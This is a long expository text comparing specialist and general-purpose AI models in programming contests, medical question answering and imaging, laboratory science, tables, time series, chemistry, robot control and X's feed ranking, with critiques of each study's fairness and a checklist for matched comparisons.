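A specialist model is worth building only if it does its job better or more cheaply than a general model. Researchers have compared the two in programming contests, medicine and laboratory science, among other fields. Their results conflict, partly because the models they compare rarely have the same size, training data or outside help.

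### Programming contests

In *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), OpenAI compared three related systems to see whether further training could replace hand-engineering. The first, o1, is a general language model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. OpenAI made the second, o1-ioi, by training o1 further on hard programming problems and adding a procedure for choosing among its answers. This system competed in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for secondary-school students. The third, o3, had more reinforcement learning but no hand-designed procedure specific to programming.

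The contest has six problems, each worth 100 points and divided into subtasks. Contestants may submit up to 50 programs per problem, and their best score on each subtask counts. OpenAI's engineers designed this procedure for o1-ioi:

1. They split each problem into its subtasks, and the model wrote 10,000 programs for each one. (OpenAI's account of the live contest gives that number per problem.)
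2. The model also wrote programs that produce random test inputs and others that check whether an input obeys the subtask's rules. The system kept 256 inputs per subtask, each approved by at least 75% of the checkers.
3. It ran every candidate on these inputs and put candidates with identical outputs in one cluster, since they probably use equivalent solutions.
4. It scored each candidate with a learned estimate of quality, and took into account errors on the generated inputs and failures on the contest's public tests. A cluster's score was its members' average, minus a penalty for every program already submitted from it. The engineers tuned the penalties on problems from earlier years.
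5. It submitted up to 50 programs, taking the best one from the best cluster and rotating through the subtasks from the hardest down. After solving a subtask, it discarded candidates for harder versions that disagreed with the solution.

OpenAI also simulated contests on Codeforces, a website that rates competitive programmers.

| System | Codeforces rating | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | 89th |
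| o1-ioi, extra training only | 1807 | 93rd |
| o1-ioi, rejecting programs that fail the public tests | 2092 | 96th |
| o1-ioi, full procedure | 2214 | 98th |
| o3 | 2724 | 99.8th |

Extra training on code added 134 points. Rejecting programs that failed the public tests, an obvious rule for a programmer to write, added another 285, and the rest of the procedure added 122.

At the IOI, o1-ioi scored 213 out of 600, which put it in the 49th percentile. Fifty random submissions per problem would have averaged 156. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it would have scored 362.14, just above the gold threshold of about 360. The selection procedure therefore recovered only 57 of the 206 points that random selection would have missed among the model's programs. When OpenAI later tested o3 on the same problems with the 50-submission limit, it scored 395.64 from about a thousand candidates per problem.

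o3 had learned to do part of the procedure's work itself. When an answer was hard to check, it often wrote a slow, simple program as well and compared its outputs with those of the fast one. This is the pattern Sutton described in "The Bitter Lesson", with learning replacing a method that people had built in.

Comparing o3 with o1-ioi doesn't isolate the effect of removing o1-ioi's hand-designed procedure. o3 had more training, and the version that attempted the IOI problems also had more recent training data, though OpenAI says the data predated the contest. People also still chose the rule for selecting o3's submissions, which was to take the 50 candidates on which the model had spent the most computation. Only a test of o3 with and without o1-ioi's procedure could show whether the procedure no longer helped or still helped but wasn't needed to win gold.

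A hand-designed procedure still helped a different model eight months later. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek et al., 2025) describes GenCluster, which NVIDIA researchers built around gpt-oss-120b, a general model whose weights OpenAI has published. They did not train the model further. GenCluster generates 5,000 programs per subtask and clusters them much as o1-ioi's procedure does. It then runs a tournament in which a language model judges each cluster in ten matches against randomly chosen clusters.

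| How 50 submissions were chosen | Score at IOI 2025 |
|---|---|
| At random | 300.10 |
| Longest reasoning | 277.36 |
| Majority vote among clusters | 314.22 |
| GenCluster | 446.75 |

The gold threshold was 438.3. Choosing the longest reasoning, shown in the second row, is close to the rule that OpenAI used for o3, yet here it did worse than chance. The amount of hand-engineering a system needs therefore seems to depend on the model. The winning score came from a single run, and the procedure was compute-intensive, using about 7.3 billion tokens to write the programs and as many again to rank them. GenCluster is a specialist only in its product layer, since the network inside it is an unmodified general model.

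### A specialist trained by generalists

NVIDIA researchers also changed the weights the following year. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) collected 22,000 past problems and had DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a general model, write worked solutions. They fine-tuned two NVIDIA models on the solutions and gave the smaller one some reinforcement learning. The table shows scores for single answers on IOI 2025 and on the 2025 finals of the ICPC, a contest for university teams.

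| Model | IOI | ICPC |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Nano, before specialisation | 21.7% | 16.9% |
| Nemotron Nano, specialised | 48.5% | 51.0% |
| Nemotron Ultra, before specialisation | 45.5% | 54.0% |
| Nemotron Ultra, specialised | 50.7% | 57.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 55.3% | 65.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 66.0% | 65.7% |

Specialisation more than doubled Nano's scores. The specialised Nano beat the unspecialised Ultra on the IOI problems, though not on the ICPC, even though Ultra uses about 18 times as many weights to process each token. On both tests, the specialised Nano and Ultra scored below DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the general model used as their teacher. When the researchers used GLM-5.2 as the teacher instead, Ultra rose to 59.4% on the IOI problems, still below GLM-5.2's 66.0%. Both specialists did beat DeepSeek-V4-Flash on a third test, LiveCodeBench Pro, so a student model can outperform its teacher.

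Ficek and colleagues then added a procedure called GenCorrect. In each of five rounds, the model writes up to 200 programs, software submits ten that differ from one another, and the model receives their scores before trying again. This raised the specialised Ultra's score from 343.9 points after the first round to 502.0 after the fifth. The researchers left the choice of subtask to the model, so they did not need the hand-designed step of splitting problems into subtasks that o1-ioi's designers had used.

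The researchers ran a further adapted version during IOI 2026, under the contestants' time and submission limits. It scored 535.4, and the best human scored 498.27. The run was unofficial and unsupervised, and it used up to 760 of NVIDIA's most advanced processors. For this run, the researchers had enlarged the last round to 1,000 programs and ranked them by running them on generated tests. The standard procedure averaged 521.72 in five later runs, with scores from 495.0 to 545.8. The adapted version's score falls within that range, so any benefit from the contest-specific changes is too small to distinguish from luck.

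The table of single answers doesn't show how GLM-5.2 would do with GenCorrect, so the specialist's win over the human contestants doesn't show that it would beat general models. These procedures also depend on automatic grading of each submission and on counting only the best result, conditions that few products share. The furniture shop, for example, can't send a customer 50 replies and count only the best one.

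### Medical models and their general relatives

By 2023, companies were building specialist language models. Bloomberg trained BloombergGPT for finance, and Google adapted its language models to medicine as Med-PaLM and Med-PaLM 2. General models soon competed with them. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) cites a finding by Zeba and colleagues that GPT-4 often did better than Med-PaLM 2, inventing fewer facts and giving more empathetic and readable answers.

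Such a result can't show whether medical training helps, because GPT-4 and Med-PaLM 2 came from different companies and different base models. In *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?*, Zhong, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested 18 vision-language models, which process both pictures and text. They paired general models with medical ones from the same family, such as Google's Gemma 3 with MedGemma. The medical models had mostly kept the architecture of the general versions and received extensive further training, or retraining, on medical data. The models diagnosed diseases and answered questions about images from 12 public datasets, which included X-rays, tissue samples, skin lesions and eye scans.

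The researchers tested the models as downloaded and after light adaptation. For diagnosis, they kept the network's weights fixed and trained a simple classifier on its representations. For questions about images, they trained the part that passes visual information to the language model and small additions to the language model. The table shows the generalists' average score minus the specialists', in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

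| Comparison | Diagnosis | Questions about images |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side adapted | −4 (−11 to 3) | −7 (−12 to −1) |
| Only the generalists adapted | 18 (5 to 31) | 9 (3 to 14) |
| Both adapted, on images unfamiliar to the specialists | 5 (−1 to 11) | 6 (0 to 11) |

As downloaded, the medical models were somewhat better, though the difference in diagnosis could be chance. After adaptation, the general models outperformed the medical ones. On CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, the general models' average score rose from 50.4%, about what guessing would achieve, to 84.5%. Adaptation left the weights unchanged, so the general networks' representations must already have contained much of the information needed to read the X-rays. The models failed at first because nothing connected that information to the right diagnosis. This is better evidence of a shared core than the similarity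 scores discussed earlier, because the general representations were used successfully for a specialist task.

The second row, however, is not a fair test of specialisation, because only one side had seen examples of the task. The third row gives both sides the same help, but on images outside the specialists' reported training. None of the rows includes the comparison most favourable to a specialist, in which both sides are adapted and the images are of a kind it was trained on. Adaptation that takes little computation can still need many examples. CheXpert has 223,414 training images, which few hospitals could match. On PAPILA, a set of eye photographs with only 364 training images, the adapted generalists averaged 77.9% against 75.9% for the best unadapted specialist. The test set had only 56 images, so that lead is weak evidence of a real difference.

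Results for text models also depend on which models the specialists are compared with. *Medmarks* (2026) compared medical models with the base models they were built from and found improvements on most of its health datasets. *LiveMedBench* (2026) tested 38 models and found that general ones consistently did better than medical ones, with GPT-5.2 leading by a clear margin at 39.2%. These findings are compatible because medical training can improve a model and still leave it behind a much larger general one. *LiveMedBench* suggests that size and varied training explain the gap. MedGemma, with only 27 billion weights, scored 5.9%, close to the 6.4% scored by Google's general model Gemini 2.5 Flash.

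*LiveClin* (2026) also ranked general models highest, but it disputes that newer general releases will keep improving on their own. On a sample of 100 cases, only GPT-5 and o3 outperformed attending physicians, by a small margin, and neither matched chief physicians. The paper recommends specialised training on top of stronger general models. If developers follow that advice, medical AI will become more specialised but still share a general core.

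### Clinical products

The products doctors use can outperform a general model without having a better network. The evidence on whether they do is divided. Zhong and colleagues report that Vishwanath's team found leading general models did better than specialised clinical tools on medical knowledge, agreement with clinicians and real clinical queries. "Profiling Hallucinations" lists OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI among the tools that did worse than general models in a similar 2025 comparison. A paper cited in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) objects that limited benchmarks limit what can be concluded from such comparisons.

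Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, reached the opposite result. They took 620 questions that doctors had put to OpenEvidence and collected answers from OpenEvidence and three general models. Then 149 practising physicians compared the answers in pairs, without knowing which system had written which, on questions from their own specialties. For each system, the researchers calculated

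win difference = (wins − losses) / comparisons

A system that wins 50 comparisons, loses 30 and ties 20 has a win difference of 20%.

| System | Accuracy | Clinical usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | 24.7% | 29.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1% | 3.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5% | −13.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.1% | −19.4% |

Several features of the study favour OpenEvidence. The main questions came from its own platform, so they are the kind its developers had tuned it to answer and its users think it is good at answering. The company also created and emailed the surveys, under a plan agreed with the researchers, and 52.3% of the physicians had accounts with it. OpenEvidence still won among physicians without accounts, though by less. It also won on questions from HealthBench, an outside test, but its win difference for accuracy fell to 14.1%. Answer length also mattered, since every system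 had a positive win difference for accuracy when its answer was the longer one, and GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter answer in 83.4% of its comparisons.

These checks make it unlikely that the whole advantage comes from the choice of questions or physicians. OpenEvidence's largest lead, 38.8%, was in the quality of its sources, which was also the result that depended least on answer length. A product can improve its sources by searching better literature, without changing the network's weights. Feng and colleagues attribute the advantage to engineering and customisation for a particular group of users, and do not conclude that general models are unsuited to the work. The result is good evidence for a specialised product but only weakly supports the claim that medicine needs a specialised core.

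The study also tested whether language models could replace the physicians as judges. The models generally ranked OpenEvidence first but disagreed on the order of the others, and GPT-5.5 strongly favored its own answers. A benchmark that uses one of the competitors as its judge could therefore misrank the systems below first place.

### Laboratory science

*Science Edge Evaluation* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents SEE, a test of 1,116 questions in chemistry, biology and materials science. Each question requires the model to interpret experimental evidence, such as a spectrum or a microscope image, and decide which conclusion the evidence supports. The four science-specialised models averaged 25.0%, while the 24 general-purpose models averaged 37.3%. Google's general-purpose model Gemini 4 Argon scored highest, at 54.9%.

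The test included only four specialists, all from the Intern-S family, so a weakness in that family would look like a weakness of specialisation. Han and colleagues explain that few other science models can process the images. They also caution that the comparison does not separate the effect of specialisation from the effects of size, training or settings. Some of the general models ran with extended reasoning, and several were months newer than the oldest specialist. The researchers work at Alibaba, which makes some of the general models in the test. However, they counted Claude models' refusals to answer some biology questions as errors, which lowered the general models' average.

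The two groups' scores also overlap. Intern-S2 Preview-397B scored 29.0%, higher than several of the general models. This suggests only that buying a science model does not guarantee better scientific reasoning.

Intern-S1-Pro, one of the four specialists in SEE, was the generalist in an earlier comparison by its developers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory. *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) describes the model as a "specializable generalist" with a trillion weights, trained on both scientific and general material. The developers compared it with Biology-Instruction, a model specialised in DNA, RNA and protein sequences. Both models learned from the same underlying biological data, but the developers rewrote the data in more fluent prose for Intern-S1-Pro.

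Intern-S1-Pro averaged 52.45 across 21 tasks, and the specialist averaged 39.24. The specialist did better on only four tasks, including recognising families of non-coding RNA, where it scored 63.09 and Intern-S1-Pro scored 34.50. Two tasks account for almost half of the difference between the averages. On one of them, predicting how brightly proteins fluoresce, Intern-S1-Pro scored 78.14 and the specialist 2.57. The specialist may have failed to learn this task at all, perhaps for a reason that has little to do with its narrowness.

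The paper presents the result as evidence that general ability helps a model use specialised data. But Intern-S1-Pro's developers ran the test, and they attribute its advantage partly to its larger size. They don't give the specialist's size, so readers can't tell how much of the gap is due to size, and a narrow model with a trillion weights might have done as well.

The same paper reports scores for other general models on these biology tasks. GPT-5.2 scored 10.2, Gemini 3 Pro 12.0 and Kimi K2.5, which is also a trillion-weight model, 10.7. All three did far worse than the specialist, so biological training data in a specialised model helped much more than general ability without it. The best result came from combining the two. This fits Dalla Riva's theorem that a generalist can match a specialist only if its training covers the distinctions the specialist's task requires.

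The developers report that mixing scientific data directly with general text can confuse a model's reasoning. To avoid this, they converted tables and symbols into ordinary sentences, varied the instructions, and began the two kinds of training data with different instructions so that the model could tell them apart. The resulting network has one set of weights, but it learned partly separate ways of working for science and for everything else.

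### A checklist for fair comparison

To attribute a difference to specialisation, researchers need to match five other things, or at least report them:

- The two models should be of similar size. Some models use only part of their network for each token, so the count should include both total weights and those in use. The specialised Nemotron Nano has 30 billion weights in total but uses 3 billion at a time.
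- Their release dates should be close, since a year of general progress can outweigh the effect of specialisation. The test questions should also be newer than both models' training data.
- Training compute should include whatever went into a parent or teacher model. Computation spent on answering belongs in the account too, because a system that writes 5,000 programs has an advantage over one that writes a single program.
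- Both sides should have access to the same data from the field. Without this, a test may measure who owned the better collection of X-rays or DNA sequences.
- Researchers should permit the same adaptation on both sides, including fine-tuning examples, prompts, search tools and the number of attempts.

The last condition can reverse a result. Suppose the furniture shop tests a general model and a customer-service specialist on its old tickets. It tests both models as supplied, then again after training each on the same 5,000 examples.

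| Model | As supplied | After training |
|---|---|---|
| General | 80% correct | 94% correct |
| Specialist | 86% correct | 93% correct |

The specialist's seller can truthfully advertise a lead of six percentage points, and the general model's seller can just as truthfully advertise a lead of eight by comparing its trained model with the untrained specialist. The first column applies to a shop with no archive, but this shop has 50,000 labelled tickets, so the second column is the relevant one. The difference there is small enough that the shop could choose on price.

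## Tests on tables, time series, molecules and robot control

Many commercial systems work on data other than text and pictures, such as a bank's table of loan applicants, a power company's meter readings, a drug firm's molecules or the joint positions of a robot arm. People often know something about how such data is structured and can build that knowledge into a network. The no-free-lunch results imply that every learner needs some inductive bias, so developers have to find out whether a general model's bias suits their data or they must supply a different one.

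### Two rules that a language model can break

Suppose the furniture shop keeps a table of open orders and wants software to predict how many will arrive late. Sorting the rows by customer name instead of date changes nothing about the deliveries, so it should not change the prediction. A function f with this property is permutation-invariant. For any table x and any reordering π of its rows,

f(π(x)) = f(x)

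A designer can guarantee this by making the network process each row separately with the same weights and then add up the results. The total is the same whatever order the rows are in, even if the network is badly trained.

A molecule's energy depends on where its atoms are relative to one another, not on which way the molecule faces. If one atom is at (0, 0, 0) and another at (1, 0, 0), a quarter turn can move the second to (0, 1, 0), but the distance between them is still 1. A network that receives only distances must give the same energy before and after the turn.

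Neither guarantee holds for a language model. It receives the two versions of the table as different sequences of tokens, and the same is true of the two sets of coordinates. *The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, 2026) identifies two causes of this sensitivity to order in the transformers that generate text. Positional encoding marks each token with its place in the sequence. The causal mask lets a token draw only on earlier tokens, so the model encodes the first row without using the others and the last row using all of them. Egressy and Stühmer, whom Rezaee cites, could prove that a language model is unaffected by reordering only after replacing both mechanisms.

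Training may still teach a model to give the same answer for most shuffled tables, but the model can fail on the next one. Changing the notation doesn't fully solve the problem either. Chemists often write molecules as SMILES strings, which list atoms and bonds without coordinates, so rotating a molecule doesn't change its string. But ethanol can be written as either CCO or OCC, and the string omits the exact three-dimensional shape that the energy depends on.

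Rezaee proposes measuring the failure directly, as the largest change in output that any reordering can cause:

max over π of | f(x) − f(π(x)) |

If the shop's model predicts 12 late orders for one arrangement of the rows and 15 for another, the violation is at least 3. Only two of the studies in Rezaee's review report anything similar, and both use a weaker measure, the difference between average accuracy and accuracy for the worst arrangement.

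### Four abilities behind one score

The review covers 186 papers on nine kinds of data: tables, graphs, time series, images, chemistry, code, knowledge graphs, point clouds and protein structures. It asks whether language models can replace the architectures that people designed for such data, and separates four abilities:

- A model can describe a structure if it can state, for example, that the order of the rows is irrelevant.
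- It preserves the structure if its representation of the table keeps the information that the task requires.
- It computes with the structure if its processing respects the rule, so that shuffled rows give the same answer.
- It learns the structure efficiently if it acquires this behaviour from a realistic amount of data and computing power.

An accuracy score can't separate these abilities, so researchers have to test for them directly.

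Graphs, which consist of points and the links between them, provide one of the clearest tests. A delivery network can be written as a list of roads ("Leeds–York, York–Hull") or as a list of towns, each followed by its neighbours. Rezaee reports that when Fatemi and colleagues changed only how they wrote a graph as text, the model's accuracy varied by 4.8 to 61.8 percentage points, depending on the task. In a companion study, the same group passed the graph to the language model through a small trained encoder instead of text, and accuracy rose by as much as 73 points.

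Rezaee interprets the swings as a failure to preserve structure. That is debatable, because two texts that both list every link contain the same graph, so any loss must occur inside the model. Either way, the answer depended on something other than the graph. The size of the effect is probably out of date, since Rezaee places the study among the first attempts of 2022 and 2023, and models have improved greatly since. A current model could also write and run a short program that solves the graph problem. Rezaee classes this as orchestration, because the program does the computing and the language model only directs it. The shop might not mind, but its product would then combine a general core with a conventional algorithm.

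### Forecasting with the language model removed

Companies forecast sales, traffic and electricity use from time series, which are measurements taken at regular intervals. Several research groups adapted language models to this task, reasoning that a network that predicts the next word might also predict the next value. In *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?*, Tan, Merrill and colleagues (2024) tested three such systems. Time-LLM contains Meta's LLaMA, while CALF and OneFitsAll contain GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. All three convert the measurements into vectors, pass these through the language model, and use a final layer to turn the result into a forecast.

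Tan and colleagues made three simpler versions of each system. In one, they removed the language model and sent the vectors straight to the final layer. In the other two, they replaced it with a single attention layer or a single transformer block. They measured error in two ways on 13 datasets, which gave 26 comparisons per system. For their headline counts, they credited the simpler versions whenever any of the three did better than the original, which favours the simpler versions. The last column of the table uses their published errors to compare each original system only with the version that had no replacement for the language model.

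| System | At least one simpler version had a lower error | Removal alone gave a lower error |
|---|---|---|
| Time-LLM | 26 of 26 | 16 of 26 |
| CALF | 22 of 26 | 18 of 26 |
| OneFitsAll | 19 of 26 | 13 of 26 |

Even on the stricter count, removing the language model lowered the error at least as often as it raised it. Removal also greatly reduced computation. On weather data, Time-LLM had 6.6 billion weights and took 3,003 minutes to train, while the version without LLaMA had about 200,000 weights and took less than two minutes.

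The researchers then tested whether CALF benefited from what GPT-2 had learned from text. They replaced GPT-2's weights with random ones and trained the system on the time series. This version had the lowest error in 8 of 16 comparisons, while the normal version, pretrained on text and then fine-tuned, had the lowest in only 3. Without fine-tuning either network, however, the pretrained one beat the random one in 14 of the 16. Pretraining on text therefore helped with forecasting, but training on the time series helped at least as much.

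Another experiment shuffled the input measurements. In Tan's figures, shuffling the whole input raised the three systems' errors by 50% to 62% on data from electricity transformers and by 86% to 113% on influenza data. This contradicts Rezaee, who writes that shuffling barely changed the predictions. Errors generally rose about as much in the versions without a language model, so the language model was not the main source of the systems' sensitivity to time order. On the influenza data, though, errors rose somewhat more with the language model than without it for two of the three systems.

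Qiu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of LLMs in Time Series Forecasting*, dispute the broader conclusion. They argue that earlier tests trained models on one small dataset at a time, which gives a pretrained model little chance to transfer what it learned in pretraining. They trained a GPT-2 forecaster on 55 datasets together, then tested it on held-out data from 10 of them and on 7 new datasets. In one design, they kept GPT-2's weights fixed and trained the parts around it. The forecaster with pretrained weights had a lower error than both one with random GPT-2 weights and one without GPT-2 on 6 of the 10 training datasets and 6 of the 7 new ones.

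Comparing the results with those from removing the language model is more informative than comparing them with those from random weights, because a frozen network with random weights mostly scrambles its input. That network did worse than no network on all 17 datasets. In a second design, the researchers also trained the language model. A network that started with random weights then did better than no network on 7 of the 10 familiar datasets and all 7 unfamiliar ones, so some of the benefit came from the larger network rather than from language. The system also received written descriptions of each dataset, which a version with no language model presumably could not use.

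The two studies are compatible if text pretraining adds little when a firm has plenty of its own past data and more when the series is new. A larger language model does not necessarily help. In *Fusing Large Language Models with Temporal Transformers for Time Series Forecasting* (2025), errors rose when the researchers replaced GPT-2 with Llama 3.2 and then with Qwen models of up to 3 billion weights. They suggest that a strong bias toward treating input as language makes it harder for a model to learn from limited numerical data. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, calls the evidence mixed and warns that a test can't isolate the effect of language pretraining if it removes the language model and also changes the encoder or the tuning budget.

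Another option is to train one network on both time series and text from the start, as *Chronicle* (2026) does. Rezaee considers its results preliminary because the model is small and nobody has replicated them. If the approach works at scale, forecasting and language could share weights without adaptation after training.

### A general learner that contains no language model

The strongest rival to language models on tables, TabPFN, is itself fairly general. It is a transformer trained on a very large number of artificial tables. In each table, some rule links the columns to an answer. The network is given some rows with their answers and has to predict the answers for other rows. Because the rule differs from table to table, the network has to learn a procedure for finding rules rather than memorise one.

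A user then gives TabPFN a real table. A shop might enter 500 past orders, each with its weight, shipping distance, warehouse and whether it arrived late, followed by today's orders. TabPFN predicts which of today's orders will arrive late, and its own weights don't change. A bank can use the same model weights to make predictions about loan applicants.

According to Rezaee, TabPFN outperformed boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, on small datasets. It also matched systems that automatically select and tune a model, with a reported 230-fold speed-up. Later versions handle up to 10,000 rows. Across 142 datasets, models of this kind did best on small and medium tables whose new rows resembled the old ones. Trees and other neural networks did as well or better in other cases, such as when the data changed over time. With some preparation of the inputs, TabPFN can also forecast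 time series and compete with well-tuned graph networks.

TabPFN works across fields, but it cannot write text. It shares gradient descent and the transformer with a chatbot, but not the training data or the weights. Its inductive bias comes mainly from the artificial tables it was trained on, not from an architecture designed for one field. A company that replaces a hand-built predictor with TabPFN is therefore adopting general-purpose technology, but not the core of ChatGPT.

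Language models have an advantage when there are very few labelled rows. Given the column heading "distance from warehouse", a language model can draw on what it learned in training about how distance affects delivery, whereas a tree has to learn this from the labelled rows. Rezaee finds that boosted trees overtake language models as labelled rows accumulate, and at much lower cost. Some larger claims for language models have failed. Tabula-8B's developers reported that their model, a language model trained on tables, led TabPFN and a standard tree method by 5 to 15 points. Gorla and Puduppully found test data in its training set. They also trained the same base model to follow instructions, without showing it any tables, and it reached 92.2% of Tabula-8B's average accuracy in classification.

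### Where the specialisation goes

Rezaee finds language models competitive in some other settings too. They handle mazes and maps well when the layout is given as symbols, and text-only models outperform models given the same layouts as pictures. Language models can also complete knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between entities. One such system, SimKGC, outperformed several methods designed for graphs, but it used written descriptions of the entities, which those methods were not given.

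The strongest positive result is in chemistry. MoLFormer, a transformer trained on 1.1 billion SMILES strings, outperformed graph networks on several molecular property prediction tasks. Enough chemical data apparently made up for the lack of an explicit molecular graph. Smaller models trained on SMILES strings had trouble recognising rings and branches until researchers gave them information about the graph. Because MoLFormer was trained on molecules, its results are evidence for a shared architecture but not for shared weights.

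Additions like this recur across fields, and Rezaee concludes that specialisation is moving elsewhere rather than disappearing. The protein model SaProt uses software to convert the shape of a protein's backbone into letters, which are added to the model's vocabulary. S-PLM trains a separate encoder for protein structure alongside the one for sequences. CARTE, a model for tables, builds the relations between entries into its attention mechanism. Some chemistry systems let a language model use graph software. Rezaee found no shared authors or institutions among these projects, although they may have drawn on the same earlier literature.

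Narrow and general-purpose AI can still share a large core when specialisation moves out of the architecture and into another part of the system. A developer who once needed a separate architecture for proteins may now be able to use a standard transformer with a few extra symbols. These cases still need a specialised part, but it can be much smaller than the shared part.

Larger general models might eventually make even these additions unnecessary, as Sutton's argument in "The Bitter Lesson" would suggest. To test this, Rezaee defines the gap between a general and a specialised model of size N:

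Δ(N) = error of the general model − error of the specialised model

If the general model's error falls from 10% to 5% while the specialist's falls from 8% to 3%, both improve but the gap stays at two points. Rezaee found no study in which researchers enlarged a language model and a matching specialist together and measured this gap. The review therefore provides no evidence on whether scale can close the gap.

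The review has other weaknesses. Rezaee screened the papers alone and had no second person to repeat the decisions. Instead, an independent reference rater checked the screening rule on 240 records. The two agreed on 76.7%, and chance alone would have produced 50%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, is

κ = (0.767 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) ≈ 0.53

This is moderate agreement, so another reviewer might have assembled a noticeably different collection. The database search also missed about one in seven papers that Rezaee already knew to be relevant, although tracing citations recovered them. Evidence is limited in some fields, with only one reference on code and three on chemistry. The conclusion that language models do not reproduce specialised structure is best supported for graphs, time series and images, where researchers tested it directly. No study in the review ran an equivalent test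 for tables or chemistry.

### One robot policy or many

Robot control tests can compare general and specialised versions of a single architecture. A robot policy is a network that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the company Anyverse Dynamics, compares one policy for 100 simulated household tasks with a set of policies trained on subsets of those tasks. The tasks range from turning on a radio to preparing a pizza, and each configuration attempted every task ten times.

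| Configuration | Attempts fully completed | Average share of goal conditions met | Tasks completed at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared policy | 27.20% | 0.46 | 70 |
| Bank of specialised policies | 40.60% | 0.60 | 80 |
| Bank with a coordinator and learned corrections | 45.40% | 0.64 | 88 |

The researchers used earlier evaluations to choose a policy and execution settings for each task. They acknowledge that the bank's large gain of 13.4 points combines specialisation with both kinds of selection. The gain might have been smaller if they had tuned the shared policy's settings for each task.

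The public scores may also be inflated, because the researchers selected the records from batches of evaluations. On the competition's hidden test, the complete system finished 32.05% of attempts. The researchers blame this result on a memory limit that forced them to use a much smaller coordinator. But a separate submission of the action model without a coordinator finished only 30.95%. If that submission used the bank, the smaller coordinator can't explain why it fell so far below 40.60%.

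The specialised policies still share an architecture and pretraining on robot actions. The architecture combines a 2-billion-weight version of Qwen3-VL, a general vision-language model, with a component that predicts how the scene will change and another that generates movements. The policies differ mainly in their later training, like several AI shop assistants fine-tuned from one foundation model. At deployment, the system selects one policy for each attempt and gives it the full written instruction.

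Another experiment in the same study supports broad training. The researchers trained specialist policies for 12 of the tasks from three starting points. The policies completed 13.33% of attempts when training started from the general vision-language model, 20.83% when that model had first learned to predict robot actions as tokens, and 39.72% when training started from a policy already trained on all 100 tasks. The 100 tasks included these 12, so part of the benefit may come from extra practice on the same tasks.

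The paper also cites RoboDojo, a 42-task evaluation in which a fully general model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, ranked above 40 publicly available robot policies without training for the individual tasks. The model was still weak at precise and fast movements. The researchers' own system accordingly leaves moment-to-moment control of the arm to a small policy. A general language model, Qwen3.8-27B, steps in when something goes wrong, for example to tell the policy to lift a misplaced coffee filter and line it up again.

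## What deployed products are built from

The previous comparisons mostly involved research models, but a few companies have also described what runs inside products with millions of users. These accounts are weaker evidence than experiments, because companies choose what to publish and outsiders can seldom inspect the trained network. Still, some are detailed enough to show which layers a product shares with general-purpose AI and to let readers check the company's own summary.

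### X's feed

The "For You" feed on X, formerly Twitter, has one job, which is to choose posts that a user will respond to. According to PPC Land, Elon Musk promised on 10 January 2026 to publish the code behind it, and X's engineers announced the release ten days later. X's documentation, updated on 15 May, describes how the feed works (X, 2026).

The first stage, retrieval, reduces a huge number of posts to a smaller set of candidates. Recent posts from accounts the user follows come from a simple store. To find posts by strangers, the system uses one network to turn the user's history of likes, replies and shares into a vector, and another to turn every post into a vector. It then multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. If a user's vector is (0.9, 0.1), a football post at (0.8, 0.2) scores 0.74 and a recipe at (0.1, 0.9) scores 0.18, so the football post is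 more likely to become a candidate.

Next comes ranking. A transformer takes the user's history and the candidate posts, and estimates how likely the user is to take each of 15 actions on each post. These include liking it, replying, watching its video, blocking its author and reporting it. A weighted sum turns the estimates into one number:

score = Σ wᵢ · P(actionᵢ)

The wᵢ are coefficients that set how much each action counts, and are separate from the weights inside the network. X says they are positive for actions such as likes and reposts, and negative for blocks, mutes and reports, but its documentation does not give their values. In the following invented example, a like counts 1 and a reply counts 5.

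| Post | Like | Reply | Report | Score if a report counts −100 | Score if a report counts −20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photo | 10% | 1% | 0.01% | 0.14 | 0.148 |
| Political insult | 15% | 4% | 0.4% | −0.05 | 0.27 |

Changing one coefficient moves the insult from last place to first, even though the network's predictions stay the same. Someone at X has to choose the coefficients, or at least choose the goal for software that tunes them.

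X claims to have "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics" from the system. This may well be true if "feature" is used narrowly to mean an input that a programmer designs because it seems relevant, such as the ratio of an author's replies to followers. X says its transformer learns relevance from users' behaviour instead. Elsewhere in the documentation, X claims only to have eliminated hand-engineered features for "content relevance".

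Many other parts of the system are still engineered by hand. Ten filters remove posts before scoring, including duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts with words the user has muted. Two more filters run after selection, including one for spam and violence. One rule lowers the scores of repeated posts by the same author so that a single account can't fill the screen, and another adjusts the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. Together these rules determine much of what people see, though none of them defines what makes a post interesting.

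The May update makes the claim harder to assess. It added components that attach more data to each post, such as engagement counts and a score for mutual follows. X does not specify in its overview whether the ranking network receives these data. If it does, the formula for mutual follows would be the kind of feature X says it has eliminated. If only the filters or the advertising software use the data, the claim still holds.

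X says that it ported the transformer from Grok-1, a general language model whose code and weights Musk's company xAI had published in 2024. The feed's version processes posts and user actions as well as, or instead of, words. It also has a special attention mask that stops candidate posts from drawing on one another, so a post gets the same score whichever other posts are in the batch. This guarantee comes from the architecture rather than from training, like the one for shuffled tables.

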